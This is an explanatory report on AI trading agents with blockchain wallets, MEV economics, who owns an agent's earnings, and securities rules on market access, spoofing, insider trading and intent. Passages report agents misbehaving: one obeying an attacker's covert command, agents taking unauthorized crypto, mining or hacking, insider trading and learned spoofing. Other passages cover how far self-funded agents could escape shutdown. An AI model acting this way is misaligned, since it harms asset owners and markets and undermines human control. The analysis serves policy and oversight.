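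A blockchain is a shared record of who can spend what, and many independent computers each keep a copy. Every balance sits at an address that corresponds to a secret key. The holder of the key makes a payment by using it to sign an instruction. The computers check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, but not who or what produced the signature. Once they accept a payment, nobody can normally reverse it.

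Identity checks apply mainly to businesses that handle other people's cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) traces this in the US to 2013 guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The guidance treats businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only hold or spend it. An exchange therefore has to identify its customers, but someone who runs a wallet on their own computer has no customers to identify.

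Most wallets designed for agents keep a person in control, as Circle's do. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a service called Turnkey, which keeps the wallet's key in a sealed part of a processor. The agent can only request a signature, and the service checks the payment against limits on size, frequency and recipient before signing. An agent on the TON blockchain has more freedom. According to TON Docs, it has its own key and complete control over the money in its own wallet, but it has no access to the owner's main wallet, and the owner can cancel its key. The documentation's advice is to put in only what the owner can afford to risk.

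*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that sole control of a key is a poor fit for autonomous agents. It recommends putting spending caps, lists of approved recipients and emergency cancellation in or near the wallet, so that they still work if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

Sealed hardware can also prevent people from accessing an agent's money. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between the ElizaOS and Oasis projects that lets developers run agents inside such hardware on a decentralised network. If the hardware generated the key to an agent's wallet and never released it, even the developer could not take the money back.

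### How programs profit on a public blockchain

Many blockchain traders use decentralised exchanges, which are programs that hold a pool of two currencies and trade with anyone at a price set by a formula. Suppose a pool on the Ethereum blockchain holds 10,000 ether and $30 million in a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. A common formula keeps the product of the two balances constant, so buying *q* ether costs

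$30,000,000 × *q*/(10,000 − *q*),

plus a fee of, say, 0.3%. A small purchase costs about $3,000 per ether, and larger ones cost more.

Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. If the price of ether on Binance, a conventional exchange run by a company, rises to $3,030 between blocks, the pool's price remains at $3,000 until somebody trades with it. A trader can buy ether from the pool and sell it on Binance. The most profitable amount is about 35 ether:

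| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sale of 35 ether on Binance at $3,030 | +$106,050 |
| Payment to the pool | −$105,369 |
| Pool's fee (0.3%) | −$316 |
| Binance's fee for its largest customers (0.01725%) | −$18 |
| Ethereum's basic transaction fee (assumed) | −$7 |
| **Profit before bidding for priority** | **$340** |

Buying 60 ether would leave only $132, because the last ones would cost more than $3,030 each.

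Anyone watching both markets can see the gap, and only the first trade to reach the pool gets the old price, so specialised traders called searchers pay to go first. They send their trades to block builders, companies that assemble blocks, and attach a payment for priority. If a rival with higher costs could make $300 from the same gap, it would bid up to $300. The searcher in the example could win with a bid of $301 and keep $39. Builders in turn bid against one another to have their block added, and the payment goes to a validator, the participant that the network has picked to add the next block.

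The searcher also risks a loss because it normally waits for the purchase to go through before selling on Binance. If the Binance price falls to $3,015 in the meantime, the searcher loses $486, including its $301 bid.

Profit from choosing or influencing the order of transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Some of it comes from price differences between two decentralised exchanges. A program can buy on one exchange and sell on the other in a single transaction, so that either both trades go through or neither does. It can also borrow the money for the trades through a flash loan, which is repaid within the same transaction, so it needs little money of its own.

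Traders can also profit from liquidations. Suppose a borrower deposits ether worth $15,000 with a lending program and borrows $10,000. If the ether falls to $12,000, the program may let anyone repay part of the loan in return for some of the ether at a discount. A trader who repays $5,000 and receives ether worth $5,250 makes $250, minus fees and the bid for priority.

A third kind, the sandwich attack, takes money directly from another trader. The attacker sees a large pending purchase, buys just before it, and sells just after it at the higher price the victim's purchase has caused.

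Anyone can see the prices, loans and waiting orders behind these trades, and none of the trades depends on a better estimate of what ether is worth. An agent that reasons well therefore gains little unless it finds an opportunity that others have missed or can get its transaction placed first in the block.

### How much of the profit searchers keep

*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much searchers made on Ethereum from trades like the one in the example. It identified 7.2 million of these arbitrages by 19 large searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. The blockchain shows only the purchase from the pool, so the researchers inferred the sale on the conventional exchange. They measured when each searcher's trades would typically have been most profitable to close, usually within a second or two, and assumed that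 the searcher sold then.

The 19 searchers earned $233.8 million before paying for priority. Adding up the payments that Wu and colleagues list for each searcher shows that builders received about 61% of it:

| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million (66%) | $24.3 million |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million (81%) | $13.7 million |
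| "Kayle" (the researchers' label) | $28.3 million | $16.0 million (57%) | $12.3 million |
| The other 16 | $63.0 million | $23.2 million (37%) | $39.8 million |
| All 19 | $233.8 million | $143.7 million (61%) | $90.1 million |

The three largest searchers earned 73% of the revenue but only 56% of the profit. However, Wintermute and SCP each belonged to the same business as a builder, so part of what they paid stayed within that business. SCP's builder, beaverbuild, made $66.7 million from building blocks, about six times what SCP kept from its arbitrage in those blocks. Much of the remaining money went to validators. The three leading builders bid about $826 million for the right to have their blocks added and kept about $169 million, although these sums include payments for all kinds of transactions.

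The market also became more concentrated. Wu and colleagues began with 23 labelled searchers, including four whose profits they could not estimate. Only 11 were still active in early 2025, and by then the top three took about 90% of the revenue. Kayle was a minor searcher until June 2024, when it began sending its best trades to the builder Titan. Kayle's share of trading and Titan's share of blocks then rose together, which suggests an exclusive deal, although the researchers could not observe one directly.

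Smaller searchers tended to trade less popular tokens. Their typical trade was under $5,000 but earned between 0.2% and 1.2% before payments to builders, compared with less than 0.1% for the leaders. An agent with $10,000 could afford trades of that size. But it would need money on both exchanges, fast connections and a way to get its trades into blocks ahead of those of established firms. It would also need an account at a conventional exchange, which must belong to an identified customer.

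The $233.8 million is probably too high for the trades it covers, because it leaves out the price impact of selling on the conventional exchange. But the researchers may have missed some trades, and they could not see private rebates from builders to searchers. The figure also covers only one kind of MEV on one blockchain. Wu and colleagues say it is about the same as all the arbitrage between decentralised exchanges on Ethereum since September 2022. Both amounts are small by the standards of conventional markets. Jane Street's revenue in 2025 averaged about $157 million per trading day, so it earned as much in a day and a half as all 19 searchers did in 19 months.

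### Who owns what an agent earns

Controlling a key is different from owning the money it unlocks. A thief who copies somebody's key can spend the money but does not own it. Only a person, or an organisation that the law treats as one, can own property. No jurisdiction is known to give an AI system that status, and the US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the EU never adopted the idea.

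In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar summarises the usual position that, morally and legally, an agent is software and the person who deploys it is its operator. Its earnings therefore normally belong to that person, or to whoever supplied the money under a contract with them. This remains true even if only the agent has the key to the wallet. The owner might then owe tax on money they cannot access, and a court could order them to hand it over.

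Legal scholars have looked for ways around the need for a human owner. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could control a limited liability company with no members. A person would set up the company, sign an agreement binding the company to follow the software's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The software could then, in practice, own money and sign contracts through the company.

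The main objection to Bayern's argument is that company law generally requires a company to have a member. In Delaware, where many US companies register, a limited liability company that loses its last member must dissolve unless someone steps in to continue it. The argument relies on statutes that let a company's founding agreement change such rules, but a court might refuse to enforce an agreement written to keep a company running without members. Legislators could also change the statutes as soon as anyone used them this way. Even if the company survived, a bank would still want to know which people were behind it.

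Another possibility is a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote with blockchain tokens and whose rules run partly as software. Wyoming has let such organisations register as companies since 2021. But their members are people or companies, who can vote to change the rules or spend the money. If an agent bought most of the tokens, the agent's owner would own them and therefore most of the organisation.

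A trustee holds the money in a trust and must use it for the beneficiaries or, in some jurisdictions, for a stated purpose, which might be to keep a particular agent running. Software can't be a trustee, so a person or company would hold the money and answer to a court for how it was spent. A foundation has no owners, but people still run it. In either case, somebody else could cut off the agent's budget. A trustee who approved every request from the agent would give it more freedom, but might breach their duties as trustee.

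Lazar asks whether the law should change if an agent supports itself for years and can gain and lose money. Recognising the agent as a separate legal entity would let people who deal with it sue it, but might also let the person who deployed it avoid responsibility.

### Truth Terminal and other agents with wallets

The best-known agent with money is Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, which became a millionaire on paper in October 2024. Andy Ayrey, an independent researcher, created it by training an open language model on his conversations with Claude. Its topics on X included an absurd religion based on an obscene internet meme. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin.

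An unknown person then created a memecoin called GOAT, named after the religion. A user on X asked for the agent's wallet address, and the agent received about 1.93 million tokens. The price rose to $0.52, making the agent's tokens worth $1 million, and later peaked at $0.85, making them worth about $1.64 million. The price fell sharply at one point because someone inferred from a spelling mistake that a human was writing the agent's posts.

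The agent never controlled any of this money alone. Lazar notes that it could act only through Ayrey, who also filtered its posts and chose which messages it answered. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that he selected among branches of the model's output and developed the ones he found interesting. Ayrey himself held about 1.25 million GOAT tokens.

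Truth Terminal made none of its original million dollars by trading. The bitcoin and the tokens were gifts, and the tokens became valuable because people speculated on the agent's fame. Its posts influenced the price, but that is closer to promotion than to knowing something before other traders do.

The agent's growing holdings also legally counted as Ayrey's personal property, which created tax problems, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. In January 2025, some of its holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, was sold to buy more GOAT. The sale was private, which avoided pushing down the market price. Ayrey then set up a foundation to manage the wallets. CryptoRank reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on unrealized gains. It also reports that people control the wallets of all such agents and can sell the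 tokens sent to the agents.

Later cases mostly show how easily agents lose money or take resources that are not theirs. Marino and Juels mention Lobstar Wilde, an agent that tried to tip someone $100 in 2026 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIXBT, sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had covertly given it a command. A bank might have been able to recall these payments.

Marino and Juels also describe an agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were developing. Without being told to, it opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by contributing computing power. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a research version of GPT-5.6 Sol had spent ether from someone else's wallet without permission (Ishtiaque, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract*). The model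 needed the ether to install a program on a test network, where coins normally have no market value. In both cases, the agent obtained resources as a means to something else, much as Omohundro predicted, but it took them instead of trading for them.

Some agents now earn money through work. Visa's experimental wallet, launched in November 2026, lets an agent do creative tasks for payment in a stablecoin. According to *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026), a US cardholder first has to vouch for the agent by passing a check with their bank. This links the agent to an identified person from the start.

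### Could an agent pay its own bills?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the parts of a self-supporting agent already exist, and calls such agents an emerging possibility. An agent can have a wallet and try to earn money by trading, and some suppliers of language models and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency. None of the agents described above is known to have paid for its own computing out of trading profits.

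An agent may not need profits to keep running, however. At the prices in Barton and colleagues' tests, an agent that ran on Qwen3.7 Plus and made one trading decision an hour would spend about $14 a month, so $10,000 would pay for about 57 years of decisions, not counting the server that runs the agent's other software. With Claude Fable 5, the money would last a little over two years. A gift the size of Andreessen's could therefore keep an inexpensive agent running for a very long time, as long as the agent did not lose the money by trading. Most of the trading agents in public trials lost money.

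### What still ties an agent to people

An agent with its own key still depends on several kinds of business:

| Business | What the agent needs from it | How the business can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Computing supplier | Machines to run its software | Switch the machines off |
| Model provider | Access to a language model | Close the account |
| Stablecoin issuer | Money with a steady value in dollars | Freeze tokens at the agent's address |
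| Conventional exchange | Conversion into ordinary currency | Identify the customer and freeze the balance |

The largest stablecoin issuers can block an address because they wrote that ability into their tokens, which are programs. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in this way, but their prices fluctuate and fewer sellers accept them.

Suppose an agent has $60,000 in a stablecoin, $25,000 in an exchange account in its owner's name, and $15,000 in ether in its own wallet. If the authorities persuade the stablecoin's issuer and the exchange to freeze the funds, the agent loses access to $85,000 of its $100,000 within hours. It can still spend the ether, but only with people who accept it. It also loses its route into conventional markets, where most trading profits are.

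The remaining $15,000 would still pay for decades of decisions by a cheap model. To stop the agent altogether, someone would have to cut off its computing. That is simple if the agent runs on one company's servers and the company knows which customer is responsible, but harder if it runs a model whose weights anyone can download, on machines that belong to many different people. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and say researchers still need to work out which of these dangers are realistic.

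Marino and Juels think the danger is serious because existing controls have gaps. Criminals still launder money through stablecoins despite the issuers' power to freeze them. An agent that traded to raise funds might also go unnoticed, because its transactions would look like anyone else's. Marino and Juels propose testing models for their ability to use cryptocurrency before release, requiring a person's signature on some payments, and building a way to shut down any program that an agent installs on a blockchain.

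They also acknowledge objections to their view. Blockchain transactions are public, so investigators can trace payments, and exchanges can often connect an address to a customer. The crimes they worry about are also ones people already commit. They reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale and may pursue money as an intermediate goal that nobody gave them.

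## Rules on market access, trading conduct and liability

An agent with a blockchain key can trade on a decentralised exchange without anyone's permission. It can't send an order straight to a US stock exchange, because only the exchange's members can do that. Ordinary customers' orders go through a broker, who has most of the legal duties.

### From the agent to the exchange

Suppose an agent with $10,000 in a brokerage account decides to buy 199 shares at about $50 each.

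An AI agent cannot open a US brokerage account in its own name, because identification rules require the customer to be a person or company. Brokers must obtain each customer's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the broker must also find out which people own or control it. Somebody could open an account in their own name for an agent to use, but investigators would then know whom to question.

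The order next reaches the broker's computers, where the market access rule applies. This rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check every order automatically before it goes to an exchange. They must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

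If a software error makes the agent order 19,900 shares, costing almost $1 million, instead of 199, the broker should reject the order. If the agent receives no confirmation and sends the same order 50 times, the broker's check for duplicates should block the repeats. But the broker doesn't have to check whether a trade is wise, so an agent can lose its $10,000 through a series of normal-sized trades without exceeding any limit.

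FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, also requires brokers to supervise their staff and watch for manipulative trading. Employees who design a broker's trading algorithms must register and pass an exam. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns brokers and investment advisers that using AI agents without meaningful human oversight carries significant legal risk. A customer who writes instructions for an agent at home needs no licence. The broker may see only the resulting orders, not what the agent read or why it traded.

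US exchanges have their own controls. For most large companies' shares, they prevent trades at prices more than 5% away from the average of the previous five minutes, so a share averaging $50 could trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 in one day normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. These controls would also slow thousands of agents all making the same trade, a pattern that a broker could miss by checking each account separately.

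Finally, the broker and the exchange report the order to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders, cancellations and trades in US shares and options. Regulators built it to follow trading across brokers and exchanges. Brokers don't have to report which AI model chose a trade. If one faulty model misled thousands of customers, investigators would at first see thousands of accounts with no apparent connection. In the EU, investment firms must identify any of their own algorithms that made a trading decision.

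Tracing a decision back to its source gets harder when several agents work together. At an SEC conference in March 2025, the lawyer Katherine Forrest compared this to "a series of baton hand-offs" between agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI Presents New Frontier for Fraud Against Financial Companies* (2025). The SEC's plans for the audit trail in 2026 were mainly to manage it better and reduce its cost, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins Outlines Vision and Priorities*.

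None of these checks limits how much an agent can earn. Credit limits generally rise with the money in the account, so an agent that turned $10,000 into $10 million could place much larger orders.

### Knight Capital

The SEC's first case under the market access rule concerned an ordinary software error. In late July 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital installed new code for handling retail customers' orders on seven of its eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a signal meant for the new code switched the old function on. That function could no longer detect when it had completed a customer's order, so it kept sending orders to the market.

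While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the old function started running on those too.

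Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC found that the firm had no automatic control to compare its total exposure with its capital as orders went out, and that its procedures for installing and testing code were inadequate. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Knight intended to disrupt the market, because the rule concerns the quality of a broker's controls.

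The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost, so the loss was probably the stronger deterrent. But when a customer's agent makes a mistake, the customer bears the loss, so the broker has less to lose from weak controls. An agent's mistakes may also be harder to detect than Knight's, since an order based on a misread news story can have a normal price and size.

### Rules written for algorithms

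The EU places direct duties on firms that use trading algorithms. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, applies when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. An AI trading agent fits this definition. An investment firm that uses one must notify its national regulator and the regulator of each venue where it trades, and must be able to show that its systems are resilient and tested.

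A 2017 technical standard requires firms to test algorithms separately from live trading, then introduce them with limits on the number of instruments, orders and venues. Firms must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel every unfilled order, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. They must review and validate their systems every year. If Knight had followed these rules, it would probably have found the missing code in testing, or at least stopped trading much sooner.

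Language-model agents are hard to test this way because, unlike conventional algorithms, they may respond differently to the same data, and the model's provider may update it without the trading firm changing anything. The duties fall on investment firms and on traders with certain kinds of direct access, so someone in Paris whose agent trades through an ordinary retail account normally has no duty to notify anyone.

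India's market regulator, SEBI, published rules specifically for retail customers in February 2025, and they applied to all brokers from April 2026. Brokers must give each customer who trades by software a unique access key tied to a fixed internet address. The exchange gives algorithmic orders an identifying tag, which it can use to shut down one algorithm without affecting others. Customers who build their own algorithms must register any that exceed ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges.

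That threshold measures speed, so an agent that makes one decision every five minutes stays far below it, however much money it manages. Companies that sell algorithms face stricter rules. If customers can't see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, the seller must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A company selling a language-model agent would struggle to decide what counts as a change of logic.

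In 2015, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed Regulation AT, which would have required some automated traders to register and keep their source code available for inspection. A 2016 revision limited registration to traders with direct electronic access who averaged at least 20,000 contracts a day. Trading firms objected strongly to giving the government access to their code without a subpoena, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

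The CFTC then adopted three principles that require exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order, and report significant disruptions to the agency. These principles cover an AI agent's orders without requiring anyone to register the agent. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply to AI. The staff didn't explain how rules that depend on a trader's intent apply to autonomous systems, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell.

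### Which informational advantages are lawful

US law allows traders to profit from knowing more than the other side unless a duty or specific rule forbids it. In the 1970s, a printer named Vincent Chiarella worked out the names of takeover targets from documents that disguised them, bought the companies' shares and made about $30,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he had no duty to the people who sold him the shares.

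Later law closed most of the gap that Chiarella had used. The SEC banned trading on unpublished information about tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's shares. In 1997, the Supreme Court accepted the misappropriation theory, under which a trader commits fraud by secretly using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Mondaq's *SEC’s Back to Basics Enforcement Agenda Under Chairman Atkins* describes a typical case from June 2026, in which the SEC accused JianQing Li, a former analyst at an investment adviser, of using confidential information from work to trade shares in at least twelve healthcare companies.

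If an agent finds an unannounced merger in its owner's work email and buys shares in the target, the trade breaches the employer's confidence just as a human employee's trade would.

Trading on hacked information is less clearly securities fraud. In 2007, the trader Oleksandr Dorozhko spent about $42,000 on options that would gain value if shares in the data company IMS Health fell. The SEC alleged that he had hacked into a computer to read the company's poor results before publication. He made about $286,000 overnight. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that hacking can count as securities fraud if the hacker deceives someone, for example by pretending to be an authorised user. It suggested that merely exploiting a weakness in the code might be theft instead. An agent that broke in by exploiting such a weakness would still violate computer crime law, but the securities case against its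 owner would be less certain.

EU and UK law is stricter than US law. It generally forbids trading by anyone who has inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information, even if they learned it by chance. In a US case from the 1980s, the football coach Barry Switzer was at an athletics meeting when he overheard a company director discussing a possible sale of the company, and he traded on what he heard. The court found that Switzer had done nothing illegal because the director had not passed on the information for personal benefit.

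| Source of the advantage | US law | EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of public documents | Lawful | Lawful |
| Faster reaction to public news | Lawful | Lawful |
| Satellite photographs of shops' car parks | Lawful if the seller has the right to sell them | Usually lawful |
| Merger plans overheard by chance | Often lawful, except for tender offers | Illegal |
| Merger plans in an employer's confidential files | Illegal | Illegal |

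The most promising advantages for an AI agent are in the first three rows. An agent may also combine public facts with minor unpublished details, as human analysts do, as long as none of those details would matter much to investors by itself.

A separate US rule, Regulation FD, stops companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. A company that deliberately tells an analyst about falling sales must tell the public at the same time, and one that does so by accident must tell the public promptly afterwards. The rule limits what an agent can gain by questioning investor relations staff at thousands of companies, although the agent may still learn useful details too minor to require publication.

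Prediction markets create new opportunities to misuse inside information. Some contracts now pay $1 if a company's reported revenue reaches a certain level, so an employee who knows the figure can bet on it without trading the company's shares. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's chief concern about such products is that brokers' employees will use confidential information, and that some brokers let staff trade only non-financial contracts.

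### Spoofing and manipulation

Traders can also create an informational advantage by misleading others. Suppose an agent wants to sell 200 shares at $50.04 while the highest offer to buy is $49.98. It posts an offer to buy 10,000 shares at $49.97. Other traders take this as a sign of heavy demand, and one of them pays $50.04 for the 200 shares. The agent then cancels its large offer. This is spoofing, which US futures law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

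Market makers also cancel most of their offers, usually because prices have moved, so cancelling is not itself an offence, and prosecutors have to show what the trader intended. In the first criminal trial under the US spoofing law, in 2015, they relied partly on the behaviour of Michael Coscia's trading program. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of its small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of its large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders as decoys. The jury convicted Coscia, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

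An agent could learn the same tactic from experience if it made money, without anyone instructing a programmer to build it. US price-fixing law has a similar limitation, since it generally depends on an agreement between competitors. Programs that learn to hold back their orders without communicating, as in the Wharton simulations, may therefore not break it.

### Who has the guilty state of mind?

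The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires proof of scienter, which DLA Piper (2026) summarises as intent to defraud or recklessness. An owner who tells an agent to trade on stolen documents clearly meets this standard, and an owner who discovers that an agent has been spoofing and leaves it running probably does too.

Scienter is much harder to find if the agent acts by itself, as GPT-4 did in Apollo Research's simulation of insider trading. Suppose an owner tells an agent to look for good investments and goes to bed. The agent finds an unannounced merger in the owner's work email and buys 199 shares in one of the companies for about $9,950. When the merger becomes public, the agent sells the shares at $65 each and makes about $3,000. The owner knew nothing about the merger, the developer had trained the model not to use inside information, and the broker saw an ordinary order.

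In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. In September, Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person was behind the crime. According to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), securities law "depends on pinpointing who decided what, and why".

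Courts could treat an agent's conduct and knowledge as its owner's, and they already do something similar with companies and their executives. *Corporate Law*, a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses a ruling that a company can have scienter through a chief executive who commits fraud as part of the job. The court did not apply the exception for executives who act against the company's interests, even though the chief executive had been stealing from the company, because investors had reasonably relied on his authority.

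However, this approach attributes one person's state of mind to another, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as having a state of mind. For this reason, Peterson and Nolette (2025) doubt that existing criminal law is adequate in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Even if courts treated the agent as an employee, its reasoning might be too opaque for them to establish what it intended.

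The difficulty is smaller in civil cases that don't require intent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers, and made the airline compensate a customer. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Stanford for deciding when a developer, deployer or user can avoid civil liability by blaming a system's autonomy.

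Regulators could instead punish poor supervision, which worked against Knight. The SEC could ask whether a firm had limited its agent's access to confidential files, tested the agent and kept records. The main weakness of this approach is that private customers have no comparable duty to supervise their software. In the merger example, the broker could also show that its controls had worked, since nothing about a $9,950 order was suspicious.

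Owners may find it harder to claim ignorance as more incidents become public. Giving an agent access to confidential work email and permission to trade without asking might look unlucky in 2026 but reckless a few years later. A company's knowledge is already an issue in the Hugging Face case. On 29 September, a nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The plaintiff argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The case rests on California law, so a ruling would not settle what federal securities fraud law requires.

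Under strict liability, the agent's owner would have to pay regardless of what they knew or intended. Securities law already holds a company that sells securities to the public strictly liable if its registration statement contains an important falsehood, according to a casebook supplement from Carolina Academic Press. A 2023 US Senate bill would have made people who deploy AI in finance responsible for what it does unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, but it did not become law.

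The case for strict liability is strongest where owners can profit from not knowing what their agents know. In a US insider trading case, a court can take back the profit and add a penalty of up to three times as much. A trader who makes $3,000 could therefore have to pay $12,000. At the maximum penalty, the trade loses money on average if the chance of getting caught is more than one in four. But if the SEC can't prove scienter because only the agent had the inside information about a merger, the owner keeps the $3,000. Owners would then have a reason to give their agents wide access to information and ask few questions about their trades.

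One objection to strict liability is that it would punish careful owners for behaviour that even the model's developer could not predict. Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by making careful owners give up only their profit. That would be a weak deterrent, though, because an owner who sometimes escaped detection would still profit on average.

Strict liability also suits insider trading better than spoofing. A court can establish that an agent had a confidential document and then bought the shares. But if spoofing no longer required intent, every market maker who cancelled an offer might be guilty, so lawmakers would need to redefine it by behaviour, such as repeatedly cancelling large offers just after small trades on the other side. An agent could then learn to stay just outside that definition. Davis Polk reports Hall's view that agentic AI threatens the law of manipulation "in a particularly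 direct way", because that law is based on the assumption that somebody intends to mislead the market.

Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the SEC to test the law case by case, as Davis Polk notes the SEC did with cryptocurrency. LexBlog makes the same comparison and predicts that developers, platforms and users will blame one another until Congress provides a clearer framework. All these approaches need a person or company to hold responsible, and a court might have no one to fine if nobody could identify who had deployed an agent with its own blockchain wallet.

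### What regulators had said by the end of 2026

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading. Robinhood had opened its platform to agents less than a month earlier. Among other US brokers, Public launched a similar product in March and SoFi did so in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

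Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC had approved any of these products and whether it had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They also asked when an agent's developer must register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether a broker's duties change when the customer chooses a third party's agent. Brokers state in their disclosures that they do not supervise or audit such agents. The members also asked about herding, since agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues raised in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it withdrew in 2025.

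They asked for answers by 31 July. On 13 August, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported finding no public reply. The post points out that members of the minority party can't compel an answer, and that agencies often reply to them late or in private.

In May, SEC Chairman Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He also promised not to dictate which models firms use, and rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. His general principle of responsibility is clear when a broker builds and supplies the agent. As elmerdata.ai argues, it is much less clear when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects them, because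 any of the three could be the one that "deployed" the agent.

The SEC's examination priorities for 2027, published in October, include cybersecurity and "super intelligence threats", according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*.

FINRA has been more specific about agents. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) was the first in the annual series to have a separate section on generative AI and, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the first to discuss the risks of AI agents. In January 2026, FINRA asked its member firms how they were using agents and managing the risks, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

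FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms had told it that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. As Almazora reports, FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended task, make errors that build on one another and leave too little evidence for an audit. It suggested that brokerage firms keep detailed logs, decide who can authorize shutting an agent down, and give agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. Following the last suggestion would keep a firm's own agents from trading at all, yet some of the same firms let customers' agents trade without asking first.

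European regulators have also relied mainly on existing law. In May 2024, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how far senior managers are accountable for harm that AI causes.

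International bodies have focused on the risks of many firms using similar systems. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, listed more correlated trading among the main risks of AI. IOSCO, the association of securities regulators, reported in March 2025 that some of its members were applying existing rules to AI while others were writing new ones.

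In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or might collude without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

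## Disclosure duties and position limits

Brokers run identity checks on every account, but most disclosure duties and position limits apply only when trades or holdings become large. Disclosure duties reveal a large trader's activity to regulators and sometimes to rivals. Position limits cap how much of a contract one trader may hold. Both apply to whoever owns or controls an agent's account.

### What large traders must disclose

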